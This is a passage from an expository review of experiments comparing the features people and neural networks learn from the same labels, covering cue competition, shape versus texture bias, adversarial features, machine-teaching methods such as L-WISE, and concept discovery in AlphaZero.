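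Suppose λ is 1, cap colour has a salience of 0.2 and gill spacing has a salience of 0.1. On the first trial, colour gains 0.2 and spacing gains 0.1. The remaining surprise is 0.7, so on the next trial they gain 0.14 and 0.07. Colour always gains twice as much as spacing, and their strengths approach 0.67 and 0.33. Spacing would have approached 1 if it had been the only cue, so colour has overshadowed it. If colour had already reached 1 before the learner saw the gills, no surprise would remain and spacing would gain nothing, an effect called blocking.

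According to an alternative theory, learned inattention, people actively learn to ignore the redundant cue. Matsuka and Corter cite an eye-tracking study by Kruschke and colleagues in which where people looked correlated with how strongly they showed blocking. Heckler, Kaminski and Sloutsky varied the salience of both cues and found less blocking when the redundant cue was more salient than the cue people had learned first. They take this as support for learned inattention. If people had fully learned the first cue, the formula above would instead predict that they learn nothing about the redundant cue, however salient it is, because surprise would be zero.

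Early experience can also lead people to ignore a cue. Trabasso and Bower had a fourth group of 40 students, for whom the relevant cue kept changing between shape and dot. On every second error, the experimenter said "correct" and, without telling the student, switched to the other cue, assigning the labels so that the student's latest answer was right. These students had a learning rate of 0.135, compared with 0.239 when both cues were relevant throughout. The two tasks should have been equally easy if students forgot the cues they had rejected, so Trabasso and Bower concluded that students ignored a failed cue for a while, even after it had become useful. Similarly, a few early photographs in which gill spacing appears not to matter could lead someone to dismiss it.

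Cue competition does not appear in every kind of learning. In two large online studies by Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), people did a task that depended on colour while irrelevant words or shapes correlated with the colours. People learned the correlations but showed no evidence of overshadowing or blocking. Schmidt and De Houwer raise the possibility that competition elsewhere comes from explicit reasoning, because someone who knows that one cue predicts the outcome may be unsure whether another does too. If so, a warning about redundant cues might reduce the competition. People who study a classifier's labels deliberately try to work out what predicts them, so their situation is closer to the experiments in which competition does appear.

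### What gives a cue an advantage

Salience affects learning from the first trial. In the 1966 experiment, shape had about 1.7 times the learning rate of the dot, although both predicted the class perfectly. In his thesis, Trabasso called a salient stimulus an "emphasizer" if it makes people more likely to attend to the relevant cue, and a "counter-emphasizer" if it draws their attention elsewhere. For example, a dark edge along the gills might help the mushroom learner notice their spacing, while a bright red cap would distract her from it. A classifier may also give little weight to a feature that stands out to people.

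Prior knowledge can outweigh differences in how the items look. Pazzani (1990), in *The influence of prior knowledge on concept acquisition*, showed 88 students pages from a photo album. Each page had a photograph of a balloon, which was yellow or purple and small or large. Another photograph showed an adult or a five-year-old child either stretching the balloon or dipping it in water. Some students had to predict whether the page was an "alpha", and others whether the balloon would inflate when the person blew into it. The right answer depended on one of two rules. Pazzani recorded the trial on which each student made the last error before six correct answers in a row, up to a limit of 50 trials. The averages were:

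| Rule | Students predicting "alpha" | Students predicting inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The balloon is small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| The person is an adult or is stretching the balloon | 30.8 | 9.4 |

Salience can't explain the difference between students in the same row, because they saw the same photographs and learned the same rule. Only the meaning of the label changed. Pazzani and Schulenburg report that almost everyone in an earlier survey thought that adults could inflate balloons more easily than children and that stretching a balloon helped, while colour and dipping made no difference. Pazzani suggests that students used beliefs like these to decide which properties to consider, but still needed examples to learn how the properties combined.

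The effect may not require a specific belief about the cue. According to *Results of Experiment*, a slide on the same research, people took 3.5 trials to learn that dipping a balloon in water led to successful inflation, but 7.6 trials to learn the same about snapping one's fingers. The slide attributes this to general causal patterns that direct attention to some properties over others, and dipping, unlike snapping, acts directly on the balloon.

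These results measure how quickly people learn, so they are only indirect evidence of which of two redundant cues people would choose. *Redundant Relevant Cues*, another slide from this work, describes a more direct test. In the training examples, either "yellow" or "stretched" is enough to identify the category, and new items then show which one each person learned. The hypothesis was that people predicting inflation would focus on stretching, while people predicting "alpha" would vary. If that is right, a category's name could affect which cue people learn from a classifier's labels. Someone who believes that red is a warning sign may pay more attention to cap colour if the mushrooms in category A are called "poisonous", even if the classifier uses only the gills.

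People also tend to begin with simple rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, had 87 people sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees varied in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, each with two values, so there were eight different bees. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but could not sort all eight correctly. For example, if a bee is good when at least two of its three features have the "good" value, going by the wings alone would give the right label for six of the eight bees.

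The researchers inferred the rule behind each person's answers at each stage and measured its complexity by its sensitivity. For a given bee, sensitivity is the number of features that would change the label if each were changed alone. A rule based only on wings has a sensitivity of 1 for every bee. The two-out-of-three rule has a sensitivity of 0 for the two bees whose features all point to the same label and 2 for the other six, so its average is 1.5. This average is also the sum of a learner's reliance on the three features, here 0.5 on each. Sensitivity rose during the lesson, as it did in small neural networks that learned the same rules. People also learned the bees that fitted a simple rule sooner than the exceptions.

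People seem to keep favouring the features they relied on early, even after they have learned a better rule. In the final part of the experiment, each bee had one feature hidden and people received no feedback. The researchers looked at 20 people who had mastered a rule for which any of the three features could have been the starting point. The more a person had relied on a feature during training, the more she relied on it in this test. With the two-out-of-three rule, for example, hiding the legs leaves no right answer when the wings and body disagree, so she has to favour one of them. Nobody could predict which one from her perfect labels on complete bees. The sample is small and the result is a correlation, so it can't establish that the early rule caused the later preference. Since each feature only partly predicted the label, the bees are a less direct case of redundant cues than Clement's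 slides.

### Cues that nobody has listed

Experimenters supplied all of these labels, but that matters less when the cues are perfectly redundant. If a classifier had labelled Clement's slides by shape in a lesson where shape and colour always went together, it would have produced the same labels as his rule. The students would have received the same feedback and could have learned colour just as easily. The experiments don't show how people respond when the labels include a model's mistakes, or when the model's feature is hard to see or describe.

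The features in most of these tasks were easy to see and describe, and the experimenters often pointed them out. Clement showed his students each feature before the lesson began. Trabasso and Bower described all five dimensions of their cards, and Pazzani told people that the photographs differed in only four ways. The learners had to choose among cues they already knew about, whereas a person studying photographs of mushrooms has to find the cues first.

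In Trabasso and Bower's formulas, a cue that a learner never considers has an a₂ of 0. P₁ is then 1 and P₁₂ is 0 for any sample size, so everyone who solves the problem uses only the familiar cue. The revised model gives the same result, because extra practice can add a second cue only if the learner has some chance of considering it.

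## Do people and neural networks taught the same labels use the same features?

In *Feature blindness* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers compared people and neural networks on artificial objects that were new to both.

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, which formed four short bars and one long one. The layout of the bars gave the object its shape, and each of five categories had its own shape. Each category also had a second cue, which differed between the four main experiments:

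- a patch of a particular colour in a particular place
- one bar of a particular colour
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole object

In one version of each experiment, shape and the second cue both predicted the category perfectly. In the other version, a fifth of the training pictures had their bars scattered at random, leaving no recognisable shape, but the second cue still predicted the category every time. A person who used only shape would get about 84% of the training pictures in this second version right, because she would have to guess among five categories whenever the bars were scattered.

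Twenty-five people took part in each version. They saw each picture for one second, chose a category and then found out the correct answer, which came from the experimenters' rule and not from a model. After every 60 training pictures, they labelled 40 new ones without feedback. Ten of these had both cues, as in training. Ten were conflict items, with the shape of one category and the second cue of another. The other 20 were single-cue items, half with only the shape and half with only the second cue. On conflict items, Malhotra and colleagues counted the category that matched the shape as correct, so each strategy produces a different pattern of scores:

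| Learner relies on | Both cues | Conflict | Shape only | Second cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

In the experiments with the single patch, the coloured bar and the patch size, people relied on shape. On pictures with only the second cue, their average accuracy was 20% to 24% when the two cues had been equally good in training, and 18% to 24% when the second cue had been better, where chance was 20%. When the second cue was better, a person who went by shape would have got about 48 of the 300 training pictures wrong. Under Trabasso and Bower's original theory, each of those errors should have made that person pick a new cue, but people did not switch to the better one.

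The colour of the whole object was easier to pick up. When it was as good a cue as shape, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was the better cue, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. The group's average scores looked as if people used both cues a little, but hardly anyone did.

The student network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Before it learned the new objects, it had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When the two cues were equally good, the network learned something about shape in three of the four experiments, but followed the second cue when the cues conflicted. When the second cue was better, the network relied on it almost exclusively. Two other convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

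Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner with no preferences would do. This learner estimates how probable each feature value is in each category by counting:

P(value | category) = (times the value appeared with the category + 1) / (pictures in the category + number of possible values)

It then multiplies the probabilities for an object's features. Suppose each category appeared 60 times, always with its own shape and colour. That shape and that colour are then each 61 times as probable in that category as in any other. On a conflict item, the two categories tie at about 49% each. If the shape was recognisable in only 48 of the 60 pictures, the factor for shape drops to 49, and the category that matches the colour leads by 54% to 43%. A learner without preferences would therefore favour colour only slightly and would not ignore either cue. People usually ignored the second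 cue, while the network largely ignored shape.

The researchers then tried to make the network more like people by starting with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted with unrelated textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape. This network learned more about the new objects' shapes, but it still relied on the second cue when that cue was the better predictor, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. The earlier training had made shape easier for the network to use without giving it a lasting preference for shape.

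As with Clement's slides, a person taught with the ordinary ResNet-50's labels would receive almost the same feedback as the people in the experiment, because the network labelled over 99% of its training pictures correctly. She would probably learn the shapes. If both cues were perfect predictors, she could agree with the network on nearly every ordinary test item but on very few conflict items.

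### Cues that people could see but not learn

People might have missed the second cue only because shape was competing with it. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue. Four groups of ten people studied 500 pictures with scattered bars, and for each group a single cue predicted the category. The groups then labelled new pictures:

| Only useful cue | People's accuracy (chance is 20%) |
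|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four features. For people, shape seems to have overshadowed patch size, since they learned something about patch size once shape was removed. People failed to learn the bar and the patch even when no other feature was available, so competition between features can't explain those failures.

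To test whether people had failed to work out which feature to look at, the researchers told new groups which one mattered, highlighted it in examples, showed each picture for three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People still scored at chance with the bar and the patch. Yet people could see the patches well enough. In a pilot study, they looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same place in another picture, and the typical click was a quarter of a patch's width from the centre.

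Malhotra and colleagues suspect that people struggle to learn the bar cue because it demands too much memory. A person has to remember the colours of five bars, compare them with the bars in earlier pictures of the same category, and rule out the colours that don't recur, all for five categories at once. "Feature blindness" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since people could see the features they couldn't learn to use.

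This suggests that when a classifier relies on such a feature, the learner stays at chance and the teaching obviously fails, unless a familiar cue accompanies the feature. In that case, she learns the cue instead, and the teaching appears to have worked.

### Categories that suit children or networks

Children and networks can also differ in which features they learn easily. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to a convolutional network trained with 20 random seeds. The experimenters labeled each object as in or out of a category based on its size, shape or surface pattern.

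The children saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six of the pairs, saying either that both objects were modis or that only one was. The children then picked out the modis from 12 new objects, six of which were modis.

Some pairs made the relevant feature easy to isolate. For example, two objects might differ only in size, with only one of them a modi. Qiu and Leong call such pairs highly aligned. In poorly aligned pairs, other properties got in the way, so the two objects might differ in shape and colour as well as size. With all six pairs labelled, the average scores were:

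| Defining feature | Children, well-aligned pairs | Network, well-aligned pairs | Children, poorly aligned pairs | Network, poorly aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Shape | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

With poorly aligned pairs, the children did best on shape and worst on size, and the network did the reverse. With well-aligned pairs, the children did well on every feature, so their ability to learn about size depends a lot on which examples they see.

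The two sets of scores are not quite comparable. A child's score was the share of the six category members that she picked, so a child who picked all 12 objects would score 1.00. The network's score was its accuracy on all the images, so a network that called every image a modi would score about 0.50. The children's averages also rest on only about eight scores each, because 24 children learned six categories each, giving 144 scores across 18 combinations of feature, alignment and number of labels.

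The study measures which features children and the network can learn, not which they would choose when either would work. From these results, we would expect children to use shape and the network to use size if both predicted the label, but Qiu and Leong did not test cases where size and shape indicated different labels.

### What makes a comparison fair

Qiu and Leong based their design on an argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone distinguishes what a person or machine does in a test from what they are capable of. If one works under tighter limits, a difference in scores may reflect those limits rather than a difference in ability. As Qiu and Leong summarise his argument, a fair comparison puts human-like constraints on the machine, puts machine-like constraints on the people, and adapts the task to suit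 each.

The study by Malhotra and colleagues gave people much less training than the network. People in the main experiments saw 300 training pictures for a second each, while the network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to the better cue with much more training. The follow-up with hints and longer viewing times addresses part of this objection, but it didn't remove the difference in memory between people and the network.

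Qiu and Leong's comparison also didn't train the network and the children under quite the same conditions. The network made 200 passes through its training data. When a pair had no labels, the network still received information about whether the two objects belonged to the same category, whereas the children heard only "Look at these!"

Firestone's objection is strongest against the claim that human and machine vision work differently at a basic level, and weaker when the question is what people will learn from a classifier's labels. Real learners have limited memory and may have time for only a few hundred examples. The same limits that make a comparison unfair could lead them to rely on a substitute cue.

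### Texture, shape and newer vision models

Texture is the best-known feature on which people and networks seem to differ. The claim comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), in which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the pictures of mixed shape and texture that later served to measure error consistency. One example is a cat with an elephant's skin. Researchers usually summarise the answers as a shape bias:

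shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither are not counted. Adults score about 0.96 and networks typically 0.2 to 0.4, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

The shape bias measure has serious problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which labels count as possible answers. When Kim and colleagues considered every label the networks could output, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average, for a shape bias of 0.16. When they considered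 only a preselected set of categories, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same pictures and the texture in 30%, for a shape bias of 0.40.

The human scores are also hard to interpret. People agreed with each other much less about the textures than about the shapes (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes). Some people may have answered with the shape because they could not identify the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. The borrowed texture also fills the background of each picture, which may have made the networks more likely to choose it.

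Burgert and colleagues tried a different test, weakening one feature at a time. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The coarse grid mainly disrupts an object's overall outline, while the fine one also breaks up the shapes of its parts. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

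| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, which learned by matching photographs with their captions, came closest to people. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothed textures, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on the shapes of small parts. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

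Both sets of results could be right, because they measure different things. Smoothing removes the texture and leaves the shape to identify the object, while a conflict item replaces the texture with a misleading one. A network that can use both cues could still classify objects when either is missing, yet follow the texture when the two disagree. Conflict items better predict where a person and a classifier will disagree, as long as both cues are recognisable.

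Changing how a network is trained can change which cue it follows. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred and low in contrast and colour, then gradually became clearer, imitating how eyesight develops from birth to the age of 25. On a collection of 1.5 million images, the ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34. One version of the new training raised it to 0.90, and another raised it to 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures (65% against 63%). Given the results of Malhotra and colleagues, it would be worth testing whether the preference for shape survives further training on a task in which another cue predicts better.

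A network can have a high shape bias without being good at recognising whole shapes, because ignoring texture is enough to raise the score. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested shape recognition more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model has to use the arrangement of the pieces to tell the animals apart.

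The test had 72 such pairs and nine animals. A model got credit only if it named both animals in a pair correctly, which would happen by guessing about once in 81 pairs. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

| Model | Pairs correct | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33, which sees only small regions | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
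| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The last two are vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. They are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP scores more than three times as high on the anagrams. The best models in the study came close to human scores. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little effect on their anagram scores.

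How closely a vision model resembles people therefore depends on the model and the test. Models trained on images with text did well on both the anagrams and the shuffled photographs, while older convolutional networks did much worse. There is less evidence about general-purpose chat models. Lu and colleagues asked three of them to find abstract shapes hidden in scenes. GPT-4o found 15%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. All three are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

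### Patterns too faint for people to see

Networks can also use patterns that people don't notice, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial item is an input that someone has altered or synthesised by optimisation so that a model's label changes or two models disagree. The change to a photograph can be so slight that a person sees no difference. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the change often alters a feature that really does predict the label, so the network's new answer need not be a malfunction.

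For two categories, A and B, let y be 1 for a picture in A and −1 for a picture in B, and let a feature assign the number f(x) to picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to indicate the right category. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after someone alters each picture slightly in the way that lowers y·f(x) the most, and some useful features are not robustly useful.

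Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, and a fixed pattern marks each pixel as plus or minus. In category A, the plus pixels are on average half a level brighter than normal and the minus pixels half a level darker. In category B, the reverse is true. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 levels, a single pixel is little help in telling the categories apart. But if a network adds up all the deviations, counting the minus pixels negatively, the total averages 5,000 for A and −5,000 for B, with a standard deviation of only 1,000, so the network can tell them apart almost perfectly. Darkening each plus pixel by one level and brightening each minus pixel by one turns a typical A into a typical B, and a person would be very unlikely to notice either the pattern or the change.

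To show that real networks learn from such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that an existing network assigned each one a randomly chosen label. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, treating the random labels as correct. To a person, the training set looks full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible objects in the training pictures had no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned from the faint alterations.

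If a classifier relies on a pattern too faint for people to see, a person who matches its labels must be using something else, such as a visible shape or colour that also predicts the label. The experiment shows that faint patterns are enough for fairly good accuracy, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them, so a person and a network may still use some of the same visible features.

### When networks predict human choices well

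Other experiments have found more similarity. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 86 pretrained networks could predict people's choices as they learned. In one task, 91 people each saw 120 pictures of everyday things, once each, and gave each picture to one of two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes. They found out after every choice whether it was right. The right choice depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was, with one of these properties assigned to each person. In a second task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures and earned more for the one with more of the relevant property.

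The researchers did not retrain the networks. They took each network's internal representation of the pictures and fitted a simple linear model to the correct answers from earlier trials. They then used that model's prediction for the next picture to predict the person's next choice. Their measure of success was McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

L is the negative log-likelihood of the person's choices, which is larger when the predictions give low probabilities to what she chose. Random guessing scores 0. Predictions that gave a 70% probability to every choice she made would score 0.49.

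Most of the networks predicted people's choices better than random guessing. The best seven in the category task and the best six in the reward task were all versions of CLIP. In the category task, 16 of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than the features used to generate the correct answers. Demircan and colleagues also show examples in which people and CLIP made the same mistakes. CLIP's training method did better than a method without text even when both used the same images, so its advantage did not come only from its larger training set. Captions may still have given it extra information about each image.

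Predicting people's choices well does not prove that a network uses the same features they do, and neither does high label agreement. Metallic objects, for example, tend to be both shiny and man-made, so a network could predict people's choices from shininess even if people were relying on whether the objects were man-made. Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed a large number of comparisons in 2023 and considered networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects.

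People and networks may also have looked more alike here than in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues because every category depended on a property that people already notice. The correct answers came from a set of 49 features that other researchers had derived from people's judgements of how similar objects are. A classifier's labels can depend on properties that people don't use when making those judgements.

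## What have experiments that teach people from models measured?

Researchers have mostly used models as teachers to help people learn categories faster, or to pass on something that only the model knew. They have rarely set out to find which features people learned. Whether an experiment can reveal this anyway depends on the answers to four questions:

- Whose labels did the learners study, a model's own or reference labels?
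- How did the experimenters choose the examples?
- What were the test items?
- Could any test item separate the model's feature from a substitute?

The question about labels matters because a model can influence a lesson without supplying any labels, for example by selecting or altering the pictures.

### Choosing the next picture

Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, wrote a program that chooses each picture in a lesson according to the learner's earlier answers. The lessons use reference labels. After each answer, the program estimates how she would label all the pictures she hasn't seen, on the assumption that she treats similar pictures alike. It measures the similarity of pictures i and j as

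wᵢⱼ = exp(−γ·dᵢⱼ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pictures in the internal representation of a neural network that the researchers had trained on the reference labels, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The estimate for an unseen picture is an average over the other pictures, weighted by similarity. Suppose only one picture is still unseen, with a similarity of 0.6 to a picture the learner called A and 0.2 to one she called B. The program then estimates a 75% probability (0.6/0.8) that she will call it A.

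To choose the next picture, the program calculates, for each candidate, what its estimates would be if the learner saw that picture and labelled it correctly, then adds up the errors still expected on the remaining pictures. It shows her the candidate with the lowest total. In practice, lessons therefore start with typical pictures and move on to borderline ones.

Johns and colleagues recruited people online to learn three Chinese characters, five kinds of butterfly, four kinds of sea-bed animal or four kinds of leaf. Each person saw three teaching pictures per category and then labelled ten new pictures per category without feedback. Between 25 and 35 people completed each combination of task and teaching method. The average scores over all four tasks were:

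| How the program chose pictures | Test score |
|---|---|
| Greatest expected reduction in errors, updated after each answer | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| The picture it expected the learner to get most wrong | 66% |
| Greatest expected reduction in errors, in a fixed order | 64% |
| Only the most typical picture of each category | 58% |

The adaptive method was no better than random choice on the leaves. Each category was a genus of several species that look different, and people often learned only one. The test included leaves from the other species, so ordinary test items were enough to show that people had learned too narrow a rule. Those items would not have exposed a substitute that worked for the whole genus.

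The program also depends on how it models the learner. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the network's measure of similarity would match people's. Suppose the network compares mushrooms by their gills, and the program is teaching the woman who goes by cap colour. When she correctly labels a red mushroom with crowded gills, the program raises its estimate that she will also be right about brown mushrooms with crowded gills. It is then less likely to show her one, although doing so would reveal her mistake.

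### Easier and exaggerated pictures

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a network both to choose pictures and to change them. L-WISE stands for "Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement". A logit is the raw score a network gives a category before converting its scores into probabilities. The researchers had also trained the network, a ResNet-50, on adversarial images so that slight alterations were less likely to change its labels.

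The researchers first checked whether the network's score for the correct category predicted how easy a picture was for people. In the main test, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. When a photograph that a person got right was compared with one that a person got wrong, the network's score was higher for the first about 72% of the time. The score predicted difficulty better than earlier measures had.

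The same score can guide changes to a picture. For a picture x, L-WISE looks for the small change δ that maximises

L_correct(x + δ) − (average of L_other(x + δ) over the other categories)

where L is the network's logit for a category. A limit, ε, on the overall size of δ keeps the new picture close to the original. In the animal test, which used only the first term, the changes raised people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Changes made in this way with an ordinary ResNet-50 had a negligible effect on people, which fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks respond to patterns too faint for people to see.

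For the teaching experiments, Talbot and colleagues chose three tasks: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of growth in the colon. The moths and lesions had made-up labels such as "Ajax" and "Leda", assigned at random for each person, so the names could not suggest which features to look at. A lesson consisted of eight blocks of 16 pictures, with the reference label shown after every answer. Pictures became harder and the changes smaller from block to block:

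| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures allowed, from the easiest up | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit on changes (ε) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone then labelled 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback. The control group had the same number of training pictures, chosen at random and left unaltered. Most groups had about 30 people, and the control groups for moths and lesions had about 60. To find out which parts of the method helped, the researchers also tested partial versions, in some of which they shuffled the order of the training pictures. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks:

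| Lesson | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Changed pictures, changes fading | 58% | 45% |
| Changed pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| Same selection of pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

On the colon task, where guessing gives 50%, average accuracy was about 64% for the control group and 68% with L-WISE. The reported gains of 33% to 72% are relative increases in the margin above guessing. On the moth task, for example, that margin rose from 22 percentage points to about 35. Training also took 20% to 23% less time.

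The full method was significantly better than the control on all three tasks, but not significantly better than the best partial versions. Changing the pictures worked best when the changes faded over the lesson, and easy pictures helped at least as much in a random order. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the full method's advantage. Six of the nine people who left the moth experiment were in the control group, and if they left because they were struggling, their absence would have made that group look better.

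### What better labelling leaves open

The gains are good evidence that L-WISE helps people label new pictures. But the test pictures were ordinary ones, so people could also have labeled them correctly using a substitute cue. In addition, Talbot and colleagues measured people's accuracy, not their agreement with the network.

Talbot and colleagues suggest several ways the changes might have helped, including by drawing attention to a relevant feature, such as the dot on each wing of the moth *Idaea biselata*, and by removing distractions. In one changed photograph of an antelope, the buffalo behind it are blurred or almost erased. In another, the network added what looks like a second antelope, so a learner could also benefit from something the network had invented.

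The results for each species are only weak evidence about whether people learned to look for the dot. People correctly identified 42% of *biselata* moths with L-WISE and 36% in the control group, an improvement of 6 points, compared with 11 to 20 points for the other three species. If people had learned to look for the dot, we might expect a larger improvement for *biselata*. However, the experiment was too small to compare species reliably, and people might have noticed the dot without remembering which name went with it.

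Choosing easy pictures could even make a substitute cue more attractive. In the earlier example, the classifier scores mushrooms by gill crowding alone, crowding correlates with cap redness at 0.9, and the two cues conflict on about 14% of mushrooms. The first block of an L-WISE lesson would include only the easiest tenth of each category, where the gills are most extreme. Extreme gills tend to go with extreme cap colours, so the cues would conflict on fewer than one mushroom in 2,500. Over all 128 training pictures, the woman who goes by colour would see about eight mushrooms on which the cues conflict, compared with 18 in the control group, so she would be corrected less than half as often.

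Changing the pictures should have the opposite effect in this example, because exaggerating the gills and leaving the caps alone would make the classifier's feature more noticeable. You can't tell from the accuracy scores which effect is stronger, because both could make the lesson easier.

A pilot experiment with skin lesions shows that people can learn something from changed pictures that doesn't carry over to real ones. The changes began at ε = 20, more than twice the limit used later, and shrank steadily until they stopped near the end of training. Accuracy then fell suddenly, and the group did not do significantly better than the control group on the final test. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people had learned exaggerated features and couldn't find the subtler versions in ordinary pictures. For instance, strong changes tended to turn all benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs,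 which hides how much real moles vary.

The pilot exposed the problem because the unaltered pictures differed enough from the lesson, but a cue common to the whole collection would be harder to detect. The skin pictures come mostly from people with pale skin, and melanoma can look different on darker skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that L-WISE could pass this bias on to learners. A learner who relied on how melanoma looks on pale skin could do well on every test drawn from this collection.

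### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

When chess players learned from AlphaZero, by contrast, the correct answers were the model's own moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers looked for ideas that the model uses and people don't.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that AlphaZero examined and rejected. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along these lines. At one layer of the network, the activity for a position is a list of 16,384 numbers. A *concept vector*, v, gives a weight to each number, and the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activity z. To find v, the researchers solved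 this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activity after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activity after t moves of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it favours vectors with few nonzero weights. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose the activity has only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives them scores of 5 and 3, so it satisfies the condition. But (0, 0, −1) also satisfies it, with scores of −1 and −4. If a second comparison has (1, 4, 3) for the preferred line and (1, 2, 2) for the rejected one, the first vector still satisfies the condition, with scores of 4 and 2, but the second vector doesn't, with scores of −3 and −2. Schut and colleagues added comparisons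 with lines that branch off at later moves because each one rules out some of the remaining vectors.

Even a vector that passes every comparison shows only that a pattern of activity accompanies AlphaZero's preferred lines. To show that AlphaZero relies on the pattern, someone would have to change that activity and see whether the preferred move changes. AlphaZero may have redundant cues of its own, like those Goodfire found in its Alzheimer's model.

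The researchers searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. For each concept, they then collected *prototypes*, other positions where the preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities.

### Testing concepts on a student network

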